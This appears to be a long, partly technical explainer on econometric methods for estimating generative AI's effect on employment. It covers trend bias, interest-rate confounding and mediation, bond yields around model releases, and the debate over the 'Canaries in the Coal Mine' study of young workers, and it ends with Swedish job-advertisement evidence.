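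The common remedy is to use changes instead of levels, as the predictive regression does for its outcome. Using changes in the AI measure too removes most of the false correlations, but also most of the information. If adoption rises by exactly one point every quarter, its change is constant and the regression can't estimate adoption's effect. The estimate therefore depends on quarters when adoption grew unusually fast or slowly, and in survey data those quarters may reflect sampling error or a new survey question.

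Reyes keeps the series in levels to preserve long-run relationships and relies on the lags to absorb the trends, as do Evgenidis and Fasianos. This is standard practice in VARs, but it makes the ordinary Granger test unreliable. One fix is to add an extra lag of every variable and leave that lag out of the test.

An easier check is to rerun the analysis with the AI measure replaced by a straight line, or by an unrelated series that has grown steadily since 2022. If the substitute predicts employment as well as AI activity does, the original regression is evidence only of a trend.

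## Allowing for interest rates and the yield curve

Interest rates are the most important control in tests of AI's effect on jobs, but they are hard to use because they can be both a confounder and a mediator.

### Why interest rates predict output and jobs

Forecasters often use the real federal funds rate, the term spread and a credit spread together. For example, *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity* (Jha, Qian and colleagues, 2025) controls for all three when testing whether company managers' outlook predicts output and employment.

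*The Federal Funds Rate and the Channels of Monetary Transmission* (Bernanke and Blinder, 1992) found that the funds rate was extremely informative about the later course of the economy. It argued that the rate reflected changes in the supply of reserves, the money that banks hold at the Federal Reserve. When reserves became scarce, banks paid more to borrow them overnight, and part of the effect on the economy came through bank loans. A firm that couldn't get a loan might put off a new warehouse and the hiring that went with it. The Federal Reserve now steers the rate mainly by paying banks interest on their reserves, but the rate still reflects its decisions. *Inside the Black Box* (Bernanke and Gertler, 1995) cites evidence that output may keep moving for two years or more after a policy change.

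Estrella and Mishkin, in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, gave two reasons why the term spread predicts recessions. When the Federal Reserve raises short-term rates, the spread narrows and growth slows over the following quarters. The ten-year yield also reflects expected inflation and real interest rates, which tend to be lower when investors expect a weak economy.

Their model uses quarterly data from 1960 to 1995 to turn the spread into the probability of a recession four quarters later. Their published figures imply roughly

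$$P = \Phi(-0.67 - 0.81\,s)$$

where $s$ is the spread in percentage points and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. A spread of 2.74 points in the third quarter of 1994 gave a probability of 0.2%, and no recession came. A spread of −2.18 points in early 1981 gave 86.5%, and a year later the economy was in recession. The spread of 0.83 points in October 2026 gives about 9%, close to the 10.6% from the Cleveland Fed's model.

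Estrella and Mishkin also tested the model on quarters outside the data used to fit it. The term spread beat share prices and two indices of leading indicators at every horizon from two quarters onwards, but it gave only a 25% chance of the 1990–91 recession. They suggested that the signal was weak partly because tight monetary policy played a much smaller role in that recession. Their companion study, *Predicting U.S. recessions* (1996), found that adding other variables to the spread typically made forecasts worse beyond one quarter.

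*Credit Spreads and Business Cycle Fluctuations* (Gilchrist and Zakrajšek, 2012) is the usual reference on credit spreads. It splits a credit spread index into a part that reflects the expected defaults of individual firms and a remainder, the excess bond premium. Economic activity fell after unexpected rises in the premium, which seem to occur when lenders become less able to bear risk. The wide spreads on cloud companies' AI bonds complicate this measure, because this method would count the extra yield as excess bond premium. A forecasting model could then wrongly predict a recession during an investment boom.

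### The long inversion and the term spread's record

The ten-year yield fell below the three-month yield in October 2022. By June 2024, according to Kitco (2024), this inversion was the longest on record. BMO Economics calculated from the timing of five earlier recessions that a recession should have begun between December 2023 and June 2024. In 2024, according to NBC Los Angeles, the New York Fed still put the chance of a recession by June 2025 at about 56%, but the economy kept growing.

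Recession probabilities are uncertain because recessions are rare. Liberty Street Economics' *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (2025) describes a method that reshuffles past yields into 999 alternative histories and re-estimates the probability in each. In April 2025, a model based on the term spread alone gave a 51% chance of a recession within a year, with a 68% range of 39% to 64%. Adding the three-month yield's distance from its three-year average raised the estimate to 75%, with a range of 67% to 82%. The second model had a narrower range but was further from what happened, because the range doesn't allow for a change in the relationship between yields and the economy.

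The spread is still useful after the latest false alarm. By the Cleveland Fed's count, eight of the ten earlier signals came before a recession, so the spread's success rate has fallen from 80% to 73%. The false alarm is a bigger problem for studies that use the spread as a baseline for measuring AI's effect.

One explanation for the failure is that the spread combines different signals. *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (Ajello, Benzoni and colleagues, July 2022) separated the effect of tight monetary policy from that of expected lower inflation. Policy was still loose at the time, which suggested a low chance of recession. Investors also expected inflation to fall, which in earlier decades had often happened because of a recession. This may explain why the curve inverted in 2022 without a downturn. The explanation is less convincing for 2023 and 2024, when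 the real funds rate was well above zero.

Another possibility is that firms and households had less trouble paying their debts than in earlier cycles. Chen, in *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, fitted recession models for eight countries on data up to 2021 and tested them from 2022 to early 2026. The model that used only the term spread wrongly predicted a US recession in 2024. Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income spent on debt payments, improved the forecasts in five countries and worsened them in France, Germany and Japan. Eight coin tosses give five or more heads 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that adding the ratio generally improves forecasts.

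A study of AI should therefore not rely on a term-spread coefficient estimated on data from before 2022. Researchers can re-estimate the coefficient on recent data, though the estimate will be less precise, or check whether their result holds without the term spread.

### How leaving out the rate creates a false effect

Suppose that employment growth $y$ depends on AI activity $x$ and the real funds rate $r$:

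$$y = b\,x + c\,r + e$$

where $e$ is unrelated to both. A regression of $y$ on $x$ alone estimates $\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)/\mathrm{Var}(x)$. Replacing $y$ by the expression above gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = b + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,r)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = b + c\,\rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_x}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between AI activity and the rate, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_r$ are their standard deviations. The last term is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if the rate has no effect on employment or no correlation with AI activity.

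Suppose AI has no effect on employment growth, and each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers employment growth by 0.4 points. AI activity has a standard deviation of 1, the rate has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.7. The regression without the rate then gives AI activity a coefficient of $-0.4 \times 0.7 \times 2 = -0.56$, so each extra unit of AI activity appears to lower employment growth by 0.56 points.

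Adding the rate to the regression removes the bias, but if AI activity and the rate have correlation $\rho$, their collinearity multiplies the standard error by $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, just as controlling for a trend does. At a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 1.4 times as large as it would be with no correlation. At 0.95 it is 3.2 times as large, and the researcher would need about ten times as many observations to recover the lost precision. With sixteen quarters of data, the smallest detectable effect rises from about 0.23 points a quarter to 0.32 at a correlation of 0.7 and to about 0.7 at 0.95, which is more than a million American jobs a quarter.

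The bias disappears completely only if the researcher measures the rate correctly. The real rate depends on which inflation measure the researcher subtracts, so it always contains some error. If a fifth of the variation in the measured rate is error, the share of the bias that remains is

$$\frac{1-0.8}{1-0.8\,\rho^2}$$

which is about a third when $\rho$ is 0.7. In the example, the AI coefficient would be −0.18 instead of 0, even with the rate in the regression. At a correlation of 0.95, nearly three-quarters of the bias would remain.

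The actual correlation depends heavily on the period and on which quarter's interest rate the researcher uses. The next table compares the midpoint of the federal funds target range at the end of each quarter, not adjusted for inflation, with a straight line representing steadily growing AI activity.

| Period of AI activity | Funds rate used | Correlation | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
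| End of 2022 to end of 2023 | Same quarter | +0.94 | 3.1 |
| End of 2022 to September 2026 | Same quarter | −0.77 | 1.6 |
| End of 2022 to September 2026 | One year earlier | +0.64 | 1.3 |
| End of 2022 to September 2026 | Two years earlier | +0.92 | 2.6 |

Most evidence suggests that employment takes one or two years to respond to interest rates. If so, leaving rates out over the whole period would make AI look harmful to jobs. With a two-year delay, for example, the rate rises of 2022 and 2023 were still reducing employment in 2024 and 2025, when AI use was growing quickly. If employment responded at once, leaving rates out would instead make AI look good for jobs. A study that controls only for the current rate may therefore correct the bias in the wrong direction.

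### How AI itself moves interest rates

All of this treats interest rates as a confounder. They are also a mediator if AI activity changes them, which it could do through investment demand, expected growth or the Federal Reserve's response.

The five largest investors in data centres spent $200 billion in 2024, and projections put their spending near $1 trillion by 2027, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026). The economist Alisdair McKay compares this with total US private investment of about $5.5 trillion and puts AI's share at about 20%. This somewhat overstates the share, since the companies also build abroad and spend on things other than AI. All else equal, so much demand for funds would raise real interest rates.

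But private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because housing investment has fallen while AI investment has grown. McKay concludes that the overall effect on rates has so far been small. However, AI may have caused part of the fall in housing investment, because data centres raise the cost of construction materials and may attract funds that would otherwise have gone into homes. If so, AI has affected the economy even though investment's share of GDP has barely changed.

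Expected growth may also have raised interest rates less than the size of the boom suggests. The natural rate of interest is the real rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, and in many models it depends on how fast consumption grows. Cristina Arellano, also at the Minneapolis Fed, points out that technology makes up about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption. She still expects AI to raise the natural rate, and perhaps inflation, in the short and medium run.

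The real funds rate is a weaker control if the natural, or neutral, rate changes. *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, a Boston Fed note, measures how tight policy is by the gap between the policy rate and the natural rate. Suppose the real funds rate stays at 1% while AI raises the natural rate from 0.5% to 1%. Policy goes from slightly tight to neutral, which helps employment. A regression that controls only for the real funds rate would count those job gains as a direct effect of AI, even though they came through looser policy.

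The evidence that the Federal Reserve responds to AI is indirect. Its minutes for June 2026 mention AI more than twenty times, up from once a year earlier. After the committee raised rates in September, the chair, Kevin Warsh, described the move as a moderate adjustment to rapid economic growth (Campbell, 2026, *After Fed rate hike, Warsh casts rising yields as sign of strength*). In October, he said that high-tech investment was leading the acceleration in capital spending, according to a Federal Reserve transcript. But CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026) links the rise to inflation during the Iran war, which is unrelated to AI. Some of the quarter-point rise was probably a response to the AI build-out, but the statements don't show how much.

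Jha and colleagues give some statistical support for the general mechanism. They estimate that greater optimism among company managers is followed by faster growth, and then by higher bond yields and tighter policy. Their score measures optimism about the economy, whatever its source, so it does not show how much AI contributed. The Fed's rule for responding to AI may also change. By late November, the AI task force Warsh set up had not settled how interest rates should respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (2026).

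### Bond yields around model releases

Bond yields change every trading day, so researchers can look for AI's effect in the days around an announcement. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. They regressed daily changes in yields on the number of trading days between each date and a release, which allows for releases that come close together.

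Long-term yields fell after good news about AI, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which measure real interest rates, also fell. Standard theory predicts that yields will rise on such news, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must pay them more.

To check whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates within the same calendar years. For the ten-year yield, the p-value was below 0.01 over the fifteen trading days either side of a release and 0.04 over thirty days. A second test, which shifted the yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction, gave p-values of 0.04 and 0.19 for the same windows. After correction for the number of bonds tested, the fifteen-day result was still significant at the 5%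 level in the first test and at the 10% level in the second, but the thirty-day result was not significant in either.

They then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to judge what each release revealed. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group and did not change significantly around the second. The result for the first group held when they left out any single release, when they controlled for economic news, and when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings or inflation announcements.

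There are still reasons to doubt that AI news caused the falls. Yields began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders had early access to the models, but other news could also have moved yields in those weeks. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chip maker Nvidia moved much outside the range seen around the random dates. It would be odd for a release to change the price of government debt but not the share price of a company that sells chips to several AI developers. The thirty-day windows also overlap so much that every trading day of 2025 falls within at least one, which leaves few ordinary days for comparison.

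The effects cannot all have been permanent. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, so thirty releases with lasting effects would have cut investors' growth forecasts by about 1.5 points. The ten-year yield was also higher in October 2026 than when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

On a second reading of the model, each release reduced the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as a disaster or an economy of abundance, by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi show that this can't be the whole explanation, because an event that makes money worthless should affect ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally, but their relative prices changed.

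*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that yields may fall because investors expect faster growth. Tax revenue rises with the economy, while most government spending does not. In official budget projections, a slowdown that cut revenue by a dollar would cut mandatory spending by only about eight cents. Faster growth therefore makes government debt safer, and investors accept a lower yield. By the paper's calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully allowed for it. The ten-year yield fell 0.09 points over fifteen days around 17 releases, which would take only about 0.013 points of extra growth on the same calculation.

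This reading fits the data better than a collapse in growth expectations, but Andrews and Farboodi found evidence against it. The cost of insuring against an American government default hardly changed around the releases, apart from some movement early in the window. Lower expected inflation could still make government bonds safer without changing that cost. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since Kung and Paron give it as about 0.7 points in one place and 1.01 in another. The argument also assumes that Congress would not use the extra revenue for tax cuts, which Kung and Paron say it did after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

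Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. AI news may therefore have no single effect on yields. Yield changes around releases also reflect only the effect of news. Borrowing to pay for data centres continues between releases and may push yields up while the news pushes them down.

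### Working out the total effect

Suppose that one unit of AI activity raises employment growth by 0.3 points directly, for example because the build-out employs more electricians. It also raises the interest rate by 0.2 points, and each point on the rate cuts employment growth by 0.4 points. The total effect is

$$0.3 + 0.2 \times (-0.4) = 0.22$$

A regression that holds the interest rate fixed gives 0.30, the direct effect of AI at a given rate. This estimate does not measure how many jobs the economy would have had without AI, because it leaves out the jobs lost to higher borrowing costs.

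Leaving the interest rate out gives 0.22 only if AI was the only reason for the rate's link with AI activity. In the earlier example, the rate was 1.4 points higher for each extra unit of AI activity. If AI caused 0.2 of those points and other things, such as the response to inflation, caused the other 1.2, the estimates are as follows.

| Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Regression without the rate | $0.3 - 0.4 \times 1.4 = -0.26$ |
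| Regression with the rate | $+0.30$ |
| True total effect | $+0.22$ |

The two regressions give opposite signs for AI's effect on jobs, and neither gives the total effect. The regression that includes the rate comes much closer to the total, because AI caused only a small part of the rise in rates. The total is $0.30 - 0.4m$, where $m$ is the amount by which one unit of AI activity raises the rate, so the researcher needs an estimate of $m$. If outside evidence puts $m$ between 0 and 0.4, the total lies between 0.14 and 0.30. If AI lowers rates, as the bond studies suggest it may for long-term yields, the total is above 0.30.

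### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to control for interest rates from before the AI activity under study. This month's AI activity can't have changed last year's interest rate, so the control removes less of AI's own effect. This remedy is incomplete because AI activity changes slowly, and last year's AI activity may have influenced last year's rate. Long lags also bring back collinearity, since the rate from two years earlier has a 0.92 correlation with steadily growing AI activity. With sixteen quarters of data, a researcher can't estimate a separate coefficient for each of eight past quarters, but might instead use the average rates over the past year and the year before.

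A monetary-policy surprise is the part of a rate decision that investors did not expect. Researchers usually measure it from the change in futures prices, which reflect the rate investors expect, in a short window around the announcement. For example, a central bank might announce a decision on day 10 of a 30-day month, and the average rate implied by futures for that month might rise by 0.04 percentage points. The new rate applies only to the remaining 20 days, so the surprise is $0.04 \times 30/20 = 0.06$ points. The surprise should be unrelated to a rise in AI investment if investors already knew about the rise and had allowed for it.

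Surprises help to estimate $c$, the effect of interest rates on employment, from decades of data before generative AI. The researcher can then subtract $c \times r$ from employment growth and regress the rest on AI activity. This avoids collinearity but carries any error in $c$ into the AI estimate. Suppose the earlier data give $c$ a standard error of 0.1, and the AI coefficient has a standard error of 0.075 before allowing for collinearity, as in the sixteen-quarter example. If the correlation between AI activity and interest rates is 0.7, the AI coefficient's standard error is 0.16 with this method and 0.11 with an ordinary regression. At a correlation of 0.95, the figures are 0.20 and 0.24. The method therefore improves precision only when AI activity and interest rates are very highly correlated.

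It also assumes that $c$ has not changed, and the failure of the term spread after 2022 gives some reason to doubt that. Surprises are usually small, and the committee has only eight scheduled meetings a year. An unexpected rate rise can also reveal that the committee thinks the economy is stronger than investors did. If the committee holds that view because of AI investment, the surprise partly reflects AI investment. Bernanke and Blinder's older method is more exposed to this problem. It uses the part of the funds rate that earlier economic data did not predict, so unless those data include AI investment, it will treat any response by the committee to the build-out as an independent change in policy.

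Studying economies whose interest rates are set abroad avoids part of the problem. The European Central Bank sets one rate for the euro area, so AI adoption in Estonia has almost no influence on the rate Estonian firms face. Hong Kong pegs its currency to the dollar, so its interest rates follow American ones whatever its own firms do. In such places, interest rates can still confound estimates of AI's effect, but they hardly mediate the effect of local adoption. However, the AI build-out is worldwide, and if it raises American rates, it raises Hong Kong's too. Euro area members also respond differently to the same rate, partly because variable-rate mortgages are more common in some countries. A similar approach within one country compares occupations that differ in their sensitivity to interest rates.

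Whatever its other methods, a study should report its results both with and without controlling for interest rates. If the two estimates are close, the choice of control matters little. If they differ as much as −0.26 and +0.30, the study should say how much of the rise in rates it attributes to AI and show how the total changes with that assumption. It should also add the funds rate, the term spread and the credit spread one at a time, since AI may affect each differently. A single estimate with all three controls measures only the effect AI would have if interest rates and credit conditions never responded to it.

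## Comparing jobs that differ in exposure to AI and to interest rates

A national series gives one observation a month, while a comparison of occupations gives hundreds. Every occupation goes through the same business cycle, but AI can do much more of a bookkeeper's work than a roofer's. If bookkeeping jobs fall behind roofing jobs after 2022, the cycle can explain the gap only if it hurts bookkeeping more than roofing. Much of the dispute over AI and young workers is about whether the cycle hurt AI-exposed occupations more than others.

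### One cycle, many occupations

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A simple version is

$$\log N_{it} = a_i + m_t + \beta\,E_i P_t + e_{it}$$

where $N_{it}$ is employment in occupation $i$ in month $t$, $a_i$ is the occupation's usual size and $m_t$ is anything that moves all occupations equally in that month. $E_i$ is 1 for occupations with high AI exposure and 0 for the rest, and $P_t$ is 1 after November 2022. If employment goes from 100 to 95 in exposed occupations and from 100 to 103 in the others, $\beta$ is about −0.08, so exposed occupations have fallen about 8% behind.

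This is AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, an assumption called parallel trends. A rise in interest rates breaks it if the groups respond differently. Suppose that each point on the interest rate changes employment by $c_E$ in exposed occupations and by $c_0$ in the others. The estimate is then roughly

$$\hat\beta \approx \beta + (c_E - c_0)\,\Delta r$$

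where $\Delta r$ is the rise in the average rate between the two periods. If each point costs exposed occupations 1% of their jobs and the others 0.6%, a four-point rise opens a gap of 1.6% with no help from AI. If higher rates hurt the less exposed occupations more, the method understates the harm from AI.

Nobody can observe the job market of 2026 without AI, so researchers test the assumption indirectly. They check whether the groups moved together before ChatGPT, and they control for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. They also compare age groups, because a slump in the software business should hurt 50-year-old programmers as well as 23-year-olds. Some compare jobs within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm, such as higher borrowing costs.

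### The 19% gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the study at the centre of the dispute, uses American payroll records from ADP, a company whose clients employ more than 26 million people. The researchers revised it in August 2026 with data to June. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms with records in every month since January 2021. They sorted occupations into five groups, or quintiles, using the main exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs*. About 30% of the records had no job title, and the researchers filled those gaps from the same worker's other records where they could.

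They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile. The gap appears among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed group kept pace, its employment would have reached 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89:

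$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} = 0.19$$

The 19% in the headlines is how far one group's employment has fallen behind another's. Employment in the lagging group itself fell by 11%. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation, which compared jobs within firms. On the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Among the young, the gap comes from hiring. Layoffs would have raised the rate at which workers left their firms in exposed occupations, but that rate fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and at least as much in the exposed ones. The falls in employment were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

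Base salaries, adjusted for inflation, grew at similar rates across ages and exposure groups. Because a change in the mix of workers can distort average pay, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new recruits. Pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to the young. Starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which are largest in the well-paid jobs most exposed to AI.

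Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that an effect of AI should show up in wages as well as jobs. But if high interest rates had reduced demand for juniors, wages should have fallen too, so flat pay doesn't favour either explanation. Employers are often slow to cut pay when demand falls, which may be why hiring fell instead.

### What reduces the gap and what does not

The researchers also ran a regression, across about 600 occupations, of the percentage change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds from November 2022 to June 2026. Employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed quintile of occupations than in the least exposed (a coefficient of −0.179). The researchers then added other characteristics of each occupation to the regression.

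| Controls added | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.193 (0.033) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.174 (0.038) |
| Working from home | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.185 (0.047) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.059 (0.075) |
| All three | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.051 (0.075) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimate. Controlling for education halves it in the longer sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the shorter one, where it is no longer distinguishable from zero.

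Education could be a confounder or a mediator. Pupils and students learned less during the pandemic, and the job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. If education is a confounder, the smaller estimate, −0.09, is better. But language models are also good at the written, teachable knowledge that a degree provides. If the share of graduates is mostly another measure of exposure to AI, controlling for it removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat −0.18 and −0.09 as the two ends of a range.

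The data can't separate the effect of AI exposure from that of employing mostly graduates, because few occupations have one without the other. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates, so the regression has to extrapolate how a graduate job with almost no AI exposure would have fared. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the least exposed grew and the most exposed shrank, which is hard to explain by falling standards among graduates. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made little difference.

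#### Before ChatGPT

Employment in more and less exposed occupations did not move in parallel before November 2022. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, as office work continued from home while other jobs disappeared. That gain was gone by November 2022, and by June 2026 the exposed group's relative employment was about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

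Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a fall caused by the end of the pandemic boom should have stopped once the exposed group was back to its pre-boom position, so the later fall needs another explanation. That is reasonable, but the pace of the fall barely changed after ChatGPT's release. The exposed group lost 13 points in roughly the 28 months before it, or about 0.45 a month, and 17 points in the 43 months after, or about 0.4 a month. Extending the earlier decline would have roughly predicted the later one. The argument therefore depends on the fall before November 2022 being a correction that would have ended on its own. If it was the start of a longer decline in office jobs for the young, AI may have added little.

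#### The gap in census data

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large household survey run by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed (95% range −5.5 to +1.1), compared with 13.2 points less in the payroll records.

The gap in professional services, information and finance was similar in the two sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. These sectors employ 34% of the young workers in the payroll sample but only 22% of those in the survey, so they count for more in the payroll figure. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs fell 7 points behind in the payroll data but moved 25 points ahead in the survey.

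Some of the difference may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed its estimates of immigration for 2024, which altered the weight of each reply. Without weights, the gap rises from 2.2 points to 4.7, still about a third of the payroll figure. The gap in white-collar industries is thus well supported, but the evidence doesn't justify applying 19% to all young Americans.

### The case for interest rates

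The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blame rising interest rates for the payroll results and for the fall in advertisements for AI-exposed jobs after spring 2022. They analysed more than 238 million American job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, sorted by the same exposure score. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed quintile. The economists argue that these sectors are the most sensitive to the cost of capital and to economic uncertainty.

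As evidence, they point to the pandemic, when advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more than those for other jobs, and generative AI could not have been the reason. In the payroll data, young people's employment held up better in exposed occupations during the same months. Both can be true because a firm can stop advertising and still keep its staff, so a sharp fall in advertisements doesn't have to lead to a sharp fall in employment.

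#### How a hiring freeze shrinks one age group

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would shrink only the youngest age group. If an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and stops hiring for a year without laying anyone off, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members, because its 25-year-olds move into the next group and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues replace those who move up.

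The comparison with older workers is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it looks, because a hiring freeze applied equally to all ages would still reduce employment among the young but not among the experienced. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after spring 2022, and that the junior ones stabilised sooner. If firms were using AI to replace beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones.

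The freeze can explain the gap between occupations only if it was deeper in exposed ones, and their data on job advertisements suggest it was. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. In these groups, exposed and less exposed workers depend on new hiring to a more similar degree, so ageing should affect both about equally.

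The same arithmetic bears on the argument that the gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked. Suppose everyone enters an occupation at 22, and that from November 2022 firms permanently hire 21% fewer people into exposed occupations, compared with the others. The age group takes 48 months to replace itself, so after $n$ months the shortfall is

$$0.21 \times \frac{n}{48}$$

This gives a gap of 14% after 32 months, in July 2025, and 19% after 43 months, in June 2026. The actual gaps were 15% and 19%. A single lasting cut in hiring in late 2022 can produce a gap that widens for four years, so the widening is not evidence that the cause was getting stronger. But the widening does imply that relative hiring had not recovered by mid-2026, 21 months after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates. This counts somewhat against an explanation based on interest rates alone, though the Fed's rate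 was still above 3.5% and employment responds slowly.

#### The February 2026 reply

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) responded to the criticism a month later in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They split occupations into those more and less sensitive to interest rates, and in both groups the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average for young workers.

When they compared jobs within the same firm in the same month, the relative decline for young workers in exposed occupations became significant only in 2024. They conceded that the earlier declines were probably due, at least in part, to factors other than AI. The later start fits the history of adoption much better, since few firms were using AI tools at work in early 2023. It also means that much of the early decline that drew attention to the study is not evidence about AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculated that almost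 half the decline for young software engineers and customer service staff had happened by June 2023.

The within-firm evidence has since weakened. The February reply put the decline at about 16% by October 2025. The August revision, which improved the match between job titles and exposure scores and filled in missing titles, estimated a decline of 6.8 log points for the most exposed quintile in June 2026 (p = 0.03). With the stricter sample rules of the original 2025 version, the estimate was 5.3 points (p = 0.26), compared with 11.7 points in that version. The second most exposed quintile has a larger and steadier decline, of 11 to 13 points. If AI exposure were the cause, employment in the most exposed jobs should have fallen most, unless the score ranks the top two quintiles badly.

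Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. They present their results as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

#### One measure, two uses

Both sides cite *The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* (Zens, Böck and Zörner, 2020), which estimated how unemployment in 32 groups of occupations responds to changes in monetary policy. Workers whose tasks were easy to automate suffered more than others when policy tightened. Iscenko and Curto Millet take this as support for their claim that rate rises hurt AI-exposed workers most.

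Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each occupation's estimated response to interest rates over two years with its AI exposure and found a negative correlation of about −0.33. Construction workers, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates and have little exposure to AI. If the correlation holds, interest rates should have narrowed the gap between occupations with more and less AI exposure, and leaving rates out understates AI's effect.

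The two readings conflict less than they seem to. In research on earlier decades, easily automated work usually means routine work, such as assembly or filing. Writing, analysis and programming also score high on exposure to generative AI, so a finding about routine work doesn't carry over to AI-exposed jobs. Matching the estimates directly by occupation is the better way to use them, and the result counts against Iscenko and Curto Millet.

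But the measure may be a poor guide to 2022. Zens and colleagues used data from before 2020, when monetary policy affected jobs mainly through industries that produce goods, such as construction and manufacturing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may miss the effect of the 2022 interest-rate rises on office work. Its occupation groups are also broad, and its estimates don't distinguish between ages, although young workers may be more sensitive to interest rates than older ones in the same job.

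These flaws affect how to read the regression table. If the measure recorded how the 2022 rate rises affected each occupation, an estimate that stayed at −0.18 after adding it would be strong evidence against interest rates as the cause. If the measure is unrelated to what happened in 2022, the estimate would stay at −0.18 whether or not interest rates were responsible. A measure based on 2022 would be a better test, and one is available for Sweden.

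### Sweden and Finland

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised its rate in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used that interval to separate the two causes. They collected 4.6 million advertisements from Sweden's largest recruitment site, from January 2020 to February 2026, and estimated

$$\log V_{it} = a_i + m_t + \beta_1 R_t E_i + \beta_2 G_t E_i + e_{it}$$

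$V_{it}$ is the number of advertisements for occupation $i$ in month $t$, and $E_i$ is 1 for the most exposed quarter of occupations. $R_t$ is 1 from April 2022 and $G_t$ is 1 from December 2022. $\beta_1$ should be negative if interest rates caused exposed jobs to fall behind, and $\beta_2$ should be negative if AI did.

| Exposure measure | From the rate rise ($\beta_1$) | Further change from ChatGPT ($\beta_2$) |
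|---|---|---|
| Swedish index based on AI test results | −0.127 (0.039) | −0.062 (0.038) |
| Score from *GPTs are GPTs* | −0.022 (0.043) | −0.096 (0.043) |

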